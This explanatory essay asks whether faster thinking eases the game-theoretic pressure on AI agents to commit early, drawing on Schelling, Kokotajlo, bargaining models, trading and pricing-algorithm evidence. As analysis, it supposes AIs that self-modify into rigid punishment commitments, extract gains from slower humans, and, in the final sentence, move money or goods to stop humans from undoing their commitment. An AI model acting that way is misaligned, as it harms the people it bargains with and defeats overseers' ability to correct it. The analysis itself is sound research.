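# Does faster thinking let an AI think before it commits? Deliberation speed and commitment races

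## What a commitment race is and where thinking speed enters

In a commitment race, each bargainer gains by binding itself to a position before the others do, although all would do better if all waited. A commitment is any step that ties an agent to a future action or rule even if it would later prefer something else. Examples include a signed contract, a public vow, and a change to a program's own code. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Researchers who study advanced AI took it up because an AI may be able to bind itself much more firmly than a person can. An AI may also think much faster than a person, and it is disputed whether that reduces the pressure to commit early or leaves it unchanged.

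The standard illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers, A and B, head straight for each other on a narrow road, and each can swerve or go straight. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves. If both go straight, they crash, which is the worst outcome for both. The numbers below are arbitrary, but their order defines the game. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

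| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A goes straight** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A's best move depends on what A expects B to do. A should go straight if B will swerve, and should swerve and take the small loss if B will go straight. Suppose A thinks B will go straight with probability p. Going straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p to A and swerving is worth −p, so going straight is better only when p is below one in ten.

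Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see it. B now knows that A will go straight, and has to choose between −1 and −10. B swerves, and A gets +1, the best payoff in the table, so A has gained by giving up an option. If B doesn't see A throw the wheel out, B's choice is unchanged and A has only lost the ability to swerve.

B can do the same, so the drivers face an earlier game in which each either throws out the wheel or keeps it. If only one throws, that driver gets +1 and the other gets −1. If both throw at the same instant, neither can swerve and both get −10. If neither throws, they play ordinary Chicken, whose symmetric equilibrium (each goes straight one time in ten, and neither can gain by changing) is worth −0.1 to each. These payoffs are in the same order as those in the table, so the earlier game is also Chicken, and the drivers have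 the same reason to look for a way to settle it in advance.

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this in the 1950s. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he traced the idea to graduate school, when he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself.

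His example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him and would like to pay $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him if he just says he will go no higher, so he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller can see that he would walk away, and so must either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

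Schelling then imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. There, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, and the bargaining ends. But if the parties have to bargain by post, each may sign a binding letter before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale, just as both drivers crash in Chicken when each has committed to going straight.

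Two of Schelling's side remarks bear on thinking speed. He denied that intelligence is generally an advantage in bargaining and said it is often a disadvantage, since an adversary too dim to understand a threat of mutual ruin cannot be deterred by it. He also observed that when parties commit themselves by binding letter, the party that no letter can reach may have the advantage, because no one else's commitment can arrive in time to deter it from making its own. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling borrowed a phrase from accident law. When both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the "last clear chance" to avoid it, because the side that still has a decision to make is the one that gives way.

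### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used this logic to raise a concern about AI. His argument is about agents that always do what is best for them given what others have already fixed. He calls them "consequentialists", using the word more narrowly than philosophers do; "best-responders" is a plainer name. A best-responder does not care how its present options came about. Even if a rival has rigged the situation out of malice, the best-responder picks the best option left.

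A best-responder will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat is fixed, giving in is the better option. In Kokotajlo's terms, it is both a bully and a coward. Reputation usually keeps both habits in check. Even a best-responder will refuse to hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if doing so would invite more bullying. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or the reputational effects too weak, for that to matter. Kokotajlo also does not think that repeated dealings solve the problem in general, because under the folk theorem almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable when a game repeats.

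When two such agents meet, the one that commits first controls much of what the other does. It can refuse to swerve in Chicken, or demand the larger share when they divide a sum. Committing first can also protect an agent, since a likely victim can ward off extortion by committing never to pay before the extortioner commits to the threat. So even an agent that doesn't want to bully anyone has a reason to commit early.

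Agents that hurry to commit do so while they know little. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities) that think for a while about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. Each commitment looks defensive, but the two AIs happen to have slightly different ideas of which demands count as bullying. When they meet many years later, each finds the other's demands outrageous, and they are locked into all-out war.

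He compares the position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass and let the pot grow. Both do well if both keep passing. But each would prefer to end the game one turn before the other does, so players who reason backward from the last turn end it on the first. In a commitment race, agents' knowledge about the world and one another grows instead of a pot, and an agent that commits can't use what it would have learned later.

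Kokotajlo argues that an advanced AI could make a commitment that leads to war, even when a human reader can see the war coming, because it has an incentive to commit before it has thought enough to choose wisely. Others may already be learning about the agent and adjusting to what they find, which gives it a reason to settle its position early. It also has a reason to wait and learn, but Kokotajlo claims that, after weighing the two, it will commit much sooner than would otherwise be best. At that point the agent may be less clever, in the ways that matter, than the reader who spots the mistake.

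This seems right as a reply to that objection, since it assumes only that the AI decides before it has finished thinking, not that the AI is dim. But how much the AI loses depends on how much too soon it decides, which the reply leaves open. An AI that commits after the equivalent of a thousand years of human thought, when two thousand would have been ideal, has probably not lost much, while one that commits after an afternoon may have lost a lot. The reply also assumes that the agents are best-responders. Making a demand first gains nothing if the other agent refuses unfair demands anyway, although agents may disagree about what is fair.

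*The Commitment Races problem* gives several answers to the further objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. A program can make a devastating commitment by altering its own code, whereas people can seldom bind themselves for life on a whim. It can also make its commitments credible more easily. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against, and reputation may restrain them less than it restrains people. None of these answers depends on how fast the AI thinks. Kokotajlo called the whole argument "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and was not certain that the problem is a big one, though in a note added in September 2020 he ranked it among the most important things to think about.

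### Three meanings of "first"

In the steering wheel example, committing first means committing earlier by the clock. Kokotajlo warns that this is not true in general. He writes that clock time is a helpful picture, but what matters is what each agent has learned about the others by the time it chooses. A faster mind has an advantage in one kind of time but not necessarily in another, so it helps to distinguish three kinds.

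Clock time is time measured outside the agents, in seconds or days. Suppose that in Schelling's postal bargaining the buyer signs on Monday, the seller signs on Tuesday, and both letters arrive on Thursday. Signing a day earlier gained the buyer nothing, because the seller signed without knowing about it. Game theorists would call these two choices simultaneous. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that they use the word to mean that each player chooses without knowing what the other has chosen, and that in many situations the flow of information matters more than the order of events.

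Thinking steps measure how much reasoning an agent has done. If two copies of a chess program start at the same time, one on a machine a hundred times as fast, then after one minute the slow copy might have examined a million positions and the fast copy a hundred million. An agent's speed is the number of thinking steps it completes per unit of clock time.

Logical time is the order in which decisions depend on one another. Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) gives the example of a chess player who considers moving a bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that it ends in defeat, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game is logically earlier than the real move because the real move depends on its outcome. Similarly, an agent that reasons about another agent's decision before settling its own decides after the other in logical time.

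Logical time and clock time can run in opposite directions. Scott Garrabrant discusses the usual example, Newcomb's problem, in *Saving Time* (2021), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics of AI safety. A very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it foresees that a player will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it foresees that the player will also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. In clock time, the predictor fills the box before the player decides. But what goes into the box depends on what the player's reasoning leads to, so in a sense the decision comes first.

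Demski offers the notion as an informal aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. Garrabrant points out that the order can be circular, as when two programs each cooperate because each can prove that the other will. He hopes to remove such loops by treating an abstract model of a choice as earlier than the choice itself, but he says the best existing mathematics of cause and effect doesn't handle that well.

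Even if logical time is a rough idea, it shows why extra thinking could hurt an agent as well as help it. To predict a rival, an agent has to get later than the rival in logical time, which it does by using thinking steps on the rival's decision. Demski observes that two agents trying to predict each other are competing to be later, but that in Chicken there is a sense in which an agent wants to be earlier. A fast best-responder might work out, before either driver acts, that its opponent is going to throw out the steering wheel. Its extra thinking would then put it in the same position as a driver who had seen the wheel thrown out, and it would swerve.

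However, speed alone does not determine which agent ends up later. A fast agent can use its steps to think about something other than its rivals. Demski also notes that a reasoner with much less computing power can sometimes predict a stronger one, provided the stronger one has settled into a reliable pattern that shows up in smaller, similar cases.

### Two answers about speed

If an agent takes s thinking steps per second and has T seconds before it must commit, it can take sT steps before committing. The two rival answers disagree about what determines T.

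One answer is that outside events set T, such as the three days a human counterpart needs to read a proposal, a court date, or the hour a message takes to arrive. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster then gets a thousand times as much thought before the same deadline. It can study the game, notice that its preferred commitment might collide with someone else's, and look for a safer one. In Kokotajlo's argument, the harm comes from agents that bind themselves in ignorance, and faster thinking lets them learn more before they do. He also grants that these agents have a real motive to learn before they act. A fast agent can satisfy much of that motive in very little clock time, with little risk that another agent commits first.

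The other answer is that the rivals set T. If a rival will commit after N steps of thought, at r steps per second, the deadline falls after N/r seconds and the agent gets N × s/r steps. For a given N, only the ratio of the two speeds matters. If the rival will commit after a million steps and both sides run at a thousand steps per second, each has about seventeen minutes, which is enough for a million steps. If both become a thousand times faster, each has one second, which is still enough for only a million steps. Each side also has a reason to commit a little before the other does, which pushes N down.

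A stronger version of the second answer does not depend on clock time at all. Kokotajlo has in mind agents that never communicate and bargain only by reasoning about one another, which people in this field call acausal bargaining. The other agents in effect observe an agent's thoughts and decide on that basis, so it cannot bluff, and it is under constant pressure to commit before thinking longer. If the race is for the earlier place in logical time, a faster processor does not obviously help at all, because it speeds up each reasoning step, while the agent is trying to commit after fewer steps.

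An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from a fixed earlier set of beliefs, called its prior, whatever it learns afterwards. This is meant to give it the benefit of committing early without having to decide early. Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) describes the idea and a serious difficulty with it for agents that keep getting smarter. Kokotajlo thinks becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent still has to judge how long to think first. When he first learned of the concept, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he has since been glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

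## Two equally fast AIs

The dispute about speed is easiest to examine when both AIs are equally fast. In an illustrative timing model with invented numbers, two such AIs have to divide a sum of 10. Each can commit to a claim after 10 thinking steps (hasty) or after 1,000 (careful), and each sees the other's claim immediately.

Two careful AIs understand the game well enough to settle on 5 each. If only one is hasty, it claims 8 before its rival has finished thinking, and the careful AI does best to accept the remaining 2. But the hasty AI knows little about the game, and one time in ten its claim ruins the deal for both, perhaps because it has misjudged what the rival can accept. Its average payoff is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the careful AI's is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If both are hasty, their claims collide 60% of the time and leave both with nothing. Otherwise they split the sum evenly, so each gets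 an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2.

| | B careful | B hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A careful** | 5, 5 | 1.8, 7.2 |
| **A hasty** | 7.2, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

An AI gets 7.2 by being hasty and 5 by being careful if its rival is careful. If its rival is hasty, the AI gets 2 by being hasty and 1.8 by being careful. Both AIs are therefore hasty and get 2 each. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each AI does better by being hasty whatever the other does, but they would get 5 each if both were careful.

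At 10 steps per second, a hasty AI commits after one second and a careful one after 100 seconds. If both become a million times faster, those times fall to one microsecond and 100 microseconds. The hasty AI still commits first and still knows only what it could learn in ten steps, and every number in the table stays the same. Any other multiplier gives the same result, because only the ratio of the two speeds matters.

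The argument is more robust when the rival is careful. Haste is then the better choice as long as hasty claims ruin fewer than 37.5% of deals, which leaves a lot of room. Against a hasty rival, haste is better by only 0.2, and that advantage disappears if the collision rate rises from 60% to 64%. Above that rate the game becomes Chicken, but much of the pressure toward haste remains. With a collision rate of 80%, each AI in the symmetric equilibrium is still hasty about 73% of the time.

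### Deadlines

Nothing in the model so far forces either AI to stop thinking. Suppose both must commit within 60 seconds because a market is about to close. At 10 steps per second, an AI has time for only 600 of the 1,000 steps that careful thought requires. At 10,000 steps per second, it can finish all 1,000 in a tenth of a second.

The optimistic answer about speed is right about this, but the payoffs are the same as before, so each AI still does better by committing after ten steps. The extra speed helps only if something else stops the AIs from committing early. If they had an enforceable agreement to take 1,000 steps before committing, the fast pair would get 5 each instead of 2. The slow pair could not keep that agreement and also meet the deadline.

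A rival can set a deadline of a different kind. In the discussion beneath Kokotajlo's 2019 essay, one reader imagined AIs haggling over a used car. A human buyer who offers $10,000 and is told that $12,000 is the final price can walk away slowly and hope the seller gives in. An AI buyer might add that the offer expires if the seller thinks for more than ten compute cycles (ticks of a processor's clock). The seller could then give only an answer it had worked out in advance. Another reader pointed out that human salespeople already use a version of this trick when they say a price is good only for today.

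A limit of ten cycles gets shorter in clock time as the seller speeds up, so a faster seller gets no extra cycles to think. If the buyer had set the limit at ten milliseconds, a seller running at a million cycles per second would have had 10,000 cycles. A buyer who wants to stop the seller from thinking has reason to set the limit in cycles, or to keep shortening a clock-time limit as processors improve.

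The seller could adopt a policy of rejecting any offer that expires before the seller has time to think. Buyers who know about the policy gain nothing by setting such short deadlines. But the policy is itself an early commitment, since the seller has to adopt it before the offer arrives, though it looks like one of the safer ones. The seller will also lose some good deals that really were urgent.

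### Whether better reasoning ends the race

The timing model holds fixed what an AI can learn in ten steps. A more capable AI might learn more from each step, so one might expect very capable AIs to collide rarely, even in a hurry.

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning, doubts that ability alone is enough. Soto accepts that it is usually sensible to expect a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to do things that look impossible to people, but makes an exception for tasks that get harder as the players improve. As a Go program gets stronger, beating a human becomes no harder, but beating a copy of itself does, because the copy improves too, unless Go has a winning strategy that a real program could carry out. Soto thinks that reaching an efficient bargain, one that leaves no way to make a party better off without hurting another, is like playing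 against the copy. As AIs improve, they find more reliable ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a little more than their share.

Soto anticipates the reply that ways to cooperate may improve much faster than ways to cheat, so that AIs of similar ability would coordinate easily beyond some level. Soto answers that this is an additional assumption, which nobody needs to predict that a better program will beat a human at Go.

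That seems fair, although the comparison with Go probably makes bargaining look harder than it is. One Go player's win is the other's loss, whereas a collision hurts both bargainers, so both have a reason to use their ability to prevent it. Suppose that better reasoning cuts the collision rate between hasty claims from 60% to 10%. Haste is still the better choice in the timing model, but two hasty AIs now get 4.5 each and lose little by racing. However, the AIs would have to reason better within their first ten steps. More steps per second would not help, because a hasty AI stops at ten.

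### Games in which the order of commitment does not matter

An AI has no reason to hurry if committing first gains it nothing. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, look for games of this kind. By an absolute commitment they mean one that its maker cannot revoke and that can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, come close to this, since other programs can in principle inspect them and their creators cannot alter them once they are running. A game is "Stackelberg resilient" if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can make such commitments, whatever the order in which they make them. (The name comes from a standard model of markets in which a leader moves before a follower.)

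A game is trivially resilient to commitments if every player likes the same outcome best and would reach it anyway. Two AIs that want exactly the same thing may well be in this position, whatever their speed. A conflict over a single coin is enough to break the resilience. Suppose player 2 has the coin and can keep it or give it to player 1, who can then set off a nuclear war. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would not destroy both of them over it. If player 1 can first commit to starting the war automatically if player 2 keeps the coin, player 2 hands it over.

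But a conflict of interest does not always create a race. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow schemes, which are programs that hold a buyer's money until a sale is complete. In one, both sides leave deposits, and the program settles disputes by checking the digital goods against a fingerprint the seller published beforehand. A seller who commits first can threaten to withhold the goods unless the buyer commits to disputing a genuine delivery, a dispute that would cost the buyer the deposit. The seller gains no money from this, so the attack assumes the seller is at least slightly malicious. In the other scheme, an outside arbiter decides disputes and occasionally gets one wrong. A false dispute might then cost the seller something, so the seller has no reason to provoke one, and the order of commitments no longer matters.

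These schemes do the same job, which suggests that designers can sometimes remove a race by changing the rules, without changing the players. Checking whether they have succeeded is computationally hard in general, though an efficient test exists for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move. Checking one player at a time is not enough. Landis and Schwartzbach give a three-player example in which no player can change the result by being the only one able to commit. When two players can commit, the one who goes first can change the result by threatening the other into making a particular commitment.

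Their players also work through the whole game before they commit. A hasty AI might not realize that it is in a resilient game, and so rush into a commitment it didn't need to make.

### Evidence from high-speed trading

Financial markets provide a long record of closely matched machines competing to be first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used millisecond exchange data for a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. Their prices normally move together, but the correlation vanishes over intervals as short as a millisecond. When one price moves, a fast enough program can buy or sell the other product before its price catches up.

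As traders got faster, the median length of these openings fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant, according to a summary of the study by the Richmond Fed (a regional branch of the American central bank). Competition only raised the speed a firm needed to win. Budish and colleagues say the cause is that exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, one order has to be first, and its sender gets the profit.

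They put the value of this one trade at about $75 million a year. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, tried to measure the whole contest, using nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. The messages included failed attempts to trade or cancel, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. Each of the hundred largest stocks had about one race a minute, and the most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived after the loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it first. The average race was worth only about £2, but they estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

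Later evidence on the size of the prize is mixed. *Rent Seeking by Low-Latency Traders* (2016) reports that prices had absorbed economic announcements faster in recent years, but the profits from trading quickly on them had not grown. The prize shrank on cryptocurrency exchanges. In *A Truckload of Satoshis*, Nemmi, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) studied traders who convert one coin into another through a third when that is cheaper than converting directly. Between 2013 and 2023 these conversions became faster and the profit on each one fell, averaging less than a dollar after fees. They suggest that prices on the exchanges may have become better aligned. The prize therefore doesn't stay constant in every speed contest. Whether it does seems to depend on whether new price gaps keep appearing for reasons unrelated to the racers.

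Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. In such a batch auction, a lead of five microseconds matters only if the news breaks in the last five microseconds of the period, which is one twenty-thousandth of its length. Otherwise firms must compete by offering a better price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would cut the market's cost of liquidity (roughly, what investors pay to trade promptly) by 17%.

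The best natural test of batching came in March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from matching orders in batches every five seconds to continuous trading. The effective spread, a standard measure of trading costs, rose sharply on the day of the change and settled at a higher level. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) draws the opposite conclusion, reporting narrower gaps between buying and selling prices and more than twice as many orders waiting to trade. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a stake in continuous markets, so its conclusion calls for some caution. The change also coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which makes any before-and-after comparison shaky.

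Another remedy is to sell the head start. Arbitrum, a blockchain network, auctions a 200-millisecond advantage one minute at a time. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, found that after the auctions began, traders sent fewer duplicate orders (a costly way to improve the odds of being first) and the network earned more, relative to comparable networks. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and Taslimi (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, report that the dominant traders bid against one another at first, but later got their access through a common reseller. This weakly suggests that a few racers who meet repeatedly can find a way to stop competing, which in this case probably reduced the auction's revenue.

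The trading evidence supports the timing model's claim that making everyone faster doesn't necessarily remove the reward for being first. It is much weaker evidence about the harm done by cutting thought short. Aquilina and colleagues describe these trading opportunities as so mechanical and obvious that capturing them is mainly a contest of speed. Engineers have done most of the deliberating before the race starts, and the program only reacts. A trader who loses a race has usually missed about £2 and can try again a minute later, but an AI that makes a bad commitment may be stuck with it. The market data don't measure how often hasty bargains would fail, so the model's 10% and 60% remain guesses.

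Batching would also work less well for bargainers than for traders. Suppose a referee keeps both AIs' claims sealed until there has been time for 1,000 steps. A careful AI then can't see a hasty rival's claim of 8 in time to settle for 2, so it claims 5, the claims conflict, and both get nothing. A hasty AI now earns 0 against a careful rival instead of 7.2, so two careful AIs have no reason to change. Faster AIs would need a shorter wait, so their speed is of some use here. But if each AI expects the other to be hasty, a hasty AI still earns 2 and a careful one earns 0, so the bad outcome is also stable. A stock exchange avoids this problem because it has a rule for turning conflicting orders into one price, which two bargainers lack unless they have already agreed on one.

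## A fast AI bargaining with slower humans

When one side thinks faster than the other, speed no longer cancels out of the timing model. Suppose an AI bargains with a human team and takes r thinking steps for each one the team takes. A careful AI needs 1,000 steps, so it is ready to commit in the time the team takes 1,000/r steps. A hasty team commits after 10 steps, so the careful AI commits first only if r exceeds 100, the ratio of careful to hasty thinking steps.

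With a lead that large, the AI can be careful and still claim 8 before even a hasty team has committed. The team then accepts the remaining 2. If the AI were hasty, it would also commit first, but its expected share would be only 7.2 because of the usual risk of ruining the deal.

With a smaller speed lead, the AI still faces most of the pressure to be hasty. An AI fifty times as fast as the team finishes its careful thinking after 20 of the team's steps, and by then a hasty team has already claimed 8. The AI then averages 1.8, so it would have done better to be hasty. Care is still better against a careful team, but the AI has to guess which kind of team it faces. If the team is hasty with probability q, a careful AI averages 8 − 6.2q, and haste is better once q exceeds about 13%. If the team expects a careful AI, it has a strong reason to be hasty, because it would then get 7.2 instead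 of 2.

Suppose the team needs three days to think carefully about a contract. At the model's ratio, a hurried decision takes the team 43 minutes. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes its careful thinking in just over four minutes, and if the team takes its three days, the AI has time for about eight years' worth of human thought. An AI fifty times as fast needs 86 minutes to think carefully, twice as long as the team's hurried decision takes.

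These figures hold only if the AI does all of its thinking at its own speed. It may have to wait for an owner's approval, an expert's answer or the result of a test. If more than 1% of its careful work has to happen at human speed, those steps alone take longer than the team's ten, and a faster processor wouldn't help. In the contract example, a single 45-minute phone call would take too long. The AI could make the call before the bargaining starts, but only if it knows by then what to ask.

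The humans gain little from the AI's care. In the timing model, two equally fast, hasty bargainers get 2 each. A careful AI with a large lead gets 8 and the human team still gets 2, so the AI takes the whole increase in the total from 4 to 10. The team gets only 0.2 more than it would against a hasty AI with the same lead. Speed prevents blunders here, but it doesn't stop the AI from taking the gains, and an AI with years of thinking time may get better at working out how little the humans will accept.

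### Whether the humans see the commitment in time

The AI's claim works only if the humans learn of it before they bind themselves. If they need m steps to read and understand it, the AI must finish early enough to leave them that time, so r must exceed 1,000/(10 − m). If m is 5, r must exceed 200 instead of 100. If m is 10 or more, no r is large enough, because a hasty team will commit before it finishes reading.

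The commitment also works only if the humans believe it. Suppose they think the AI's claim of 8 is binding with probability b. If they hold out, they get 5 if the claim is a bluff, but both sides get nothing if it is real. Holding out is therefore worth 5(1 − b) to them and accepting is worth 2, so they hold out whenever b is below 60%. An AI could use spare time to make its commitment short and easy to check, for instance by putting it in a public program that others can inspect. But a short commitment has less room for exceptions, so the AI may have to give up some of the benefit of careful thought.

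Economists have debated how clearly the second side has to see the first side's move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the second side sees eliminates the advantage of moving first. The game below, from an experiment on his claim, shows why. The leader chooses first, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
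|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is mild** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should be tough, because the follower will yield and the leader will get 4.80 instead of the 3.20 from being mild. But if the follower gets a report of the choice that is wrong one time in a hundred, a follower who is certain that the leader is tough will treat any report that the leader is mild as an error and yield anyway. The leader would then rather be mild and get 6.40, so the follower would be wrong to be certain. If the follower is instead certain that the leader is mild, they will ignore every report and stand firm, and the leader's best choice is to be mild. That outcome is stable, and the players would reach the same one if the follower couldn't see the choice at all.

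Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on not letting the players randomize. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which they randomize, and when the noise is small, the outcome is close to that under perfect observation. In that equilibrium of the game above, the leader is tough 99% of the time, and a follower who gets a report of mildness yields slightly less than half the time. Such a report is equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the follower can't dismiss it. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation.

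Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had students play the game for money, with a new partner in every round. When reports were 99% reliable, 13 of 20 leaders were tough in the first round and 19 in the fifth. When reports were 90% reliable, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a further session of ten rounds, also at 90% reliability, 3 of 11 leaders were tough in the first round and 9 in each of the last three. Followers mostly trusted the reports, standing firm after only 16 of 212 reports of toughness, and leaders learned to rely on that.

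This is fairly strong evidence that a little noise doesn't destroy commitment among people who have had practice. It is weaker evidence that commitment would work for an AI that makes one large demand of people who have never faced one before, because there was much less tough play at the start of the noisier games than at the end.

Observing a commitment can also be expensive, as when a team has to pay experts to audit a program. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader removes the value of committing, although the value returns if the players are less than fully rational. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, point out that all these negative results require the follower to have no doubt about what the leader has done. A follower with some doubt has a reason to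 look. Humans facing an unfamiliar AI will probably have plenty of doubt, so the time they need to understand what they find is likely to be a more serious obstacle for the AI than the cost of looking. They might also refuse to look at all, which is a separate strategy.

### Pricing software that runs at different speeds

Online retailers provide evidence of what happens when competitors react at very different speeds. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected about 3.6 million hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large American retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within the hour. A third updated its prices once a day, early in the morning, and the other two updated theirs once a week, just after midnight on Sunday.

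In the three days after a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fast retailers changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than in weeks when the weekly retailer left its price alone. This suggests that the fast retailers were reacting to the slow ones. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer, and the weekly ones charged roughly 30% more.

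Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which the faster firm commits to a rule for reacting to its rival rather than to a price. Its staff write the rule into software and revise it only occasionally. Between revisions, the software responds automatically to each change in the rival's price. The slower firm therefore has to choose its price knowing that the faster one will respond to it.

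In their worked example, two firms have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same moment, both charge 1 and both earn 1. Now suppose firm 2's software reacts immediately to firm 1's price. Firm 2 commits to its most profitable reply, which is to charge (1 + p)/2 when firm 1 charges p. Firm 1 gains little by cutting its price, because the software would cut firm 2's price too. Firm 1's best price is 1.50, and the software responds by charging 1.25. Firm 1 then earns 1.125 and firm 2 earns about 1.56.

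Here the fast firm earns more by moving last, after the slow firm has fixed its price, whereas in the timing model the side that fixes its claim first takes the larger share. The fast firm is a best-responder, but in this market its rival's high price leaves it room to undercut. Both firms also earn more than they would at equal speeds, because their customers pay higher prices.

Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and compared it with a market where all five set prices simultaneously. The differences in speed raised average prices by 5.2% and profits by 9.6%, and reduced consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by 4.1%. The fastest retailer's profit rose by 22%, and the two slowest gained about 4% each. These estimates are rough, partly because the study used Google searches as a proxy for market shares. Slower shops may also charge more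 partly because they have different customers, though shipping costs do not seem to explain the price gap.

A firm in this model can even gain by being slower. If each firm can update either once or twice per period, two firms of equal speed earn 1 each, whether both are slow or both are fast. If one of two fast firms slows down, it earns 1.08 and its rival earns 1.21. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) contains a related result about software that adjusts its prices gradually. A program that undercuts its rival too quickly also drives the rival's price down sooner, so a firm may profit by choosing a slower program.

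Fast reactions also don't replace careful thought about the rule. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost nearly $24 million. People had chosen both rules beforehand, apparently without considering how they would interact, and the software only applied them.

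The closest parallel to an AI that takes 8 of 10 is a later model in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), where a firm reacts faster than its rival and can keep the same rule for many periods. The firm chooses the rule that earns it the most while leaving the rival better off complying than resisting. It can then earn more than it would under full collusion, even if the rival cares only about the current period. In simulations where the rival learned its prices by trial and error, play soon reached the coercive outcome. Such a rival doesn't need to read the rule, because it learns from repeatedly experiencing the consequences. Humans who bargain with an AI only once can't learn about its commitment this way.

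### Binding in advance and undoing the AI's commitment

Humans who expect an AI to outpace them can commit before it starts thinking, through a law, a treaty or a standing policy. In the timing model, a head start of ten human steps is enough to make r irrelevant. If the humans use it to claim 8 hastily, their expected payoff is 7.2 and the AI's is 1.8. The slower side is now the one that acts hastily and risks blundering. For example, a legislature might forbid public agencies to pay an AI-run supplier more than a fixed price, and later discover that the cap blocks a purchase everyone wants. With a head start of 1,000 steps, the humans could think the commitment through and take 8 without that risk.

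Legislatures usually work slowly and in public, so they would find this kind of race hard to win once the AI is running. During a three-month debate, an AI a thousand times as fast as the legislators could do about 250 years' worth of human thinking, and it could commit at any point before the vote. But once a law is in force, the same slowness makes it a more credible commitment, because an AI that needs an answer by Friday can't expect a legislature to repeal the law by then.

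The law can also restrict the faster side directly. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in a law review article on pricing algorithms, argue that antitrust law cannot solve the problem because prices rise even when firms do not collude. They propose regulating when and how firms set prices. Such a rule seems less prone to hasty mistakes than a fixed price cap, because lawmakers don't have to guess the right price in advance. But it helps only if they can enforce it against the AI.

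Humans may also be able to undo the AI's commitment, for example by asking a court to void a contract or by shutting down the program that enforces it. Suppose they lose k by cancelling the AI's claim, after which the two sides settle on 5 each. They will cancel any claim above 5 + k. If k is 1, the AI can safely claim at most 6, and it can keep 8 only if k is at least 3. A careful AI would work this out and ask for less, while a hasty one might claim 8 and lose it. A low k therefore limits how much the AI can extract without slowing it down. The AI could respond by raising k, perhaps by moving money or goods before anyone can object.

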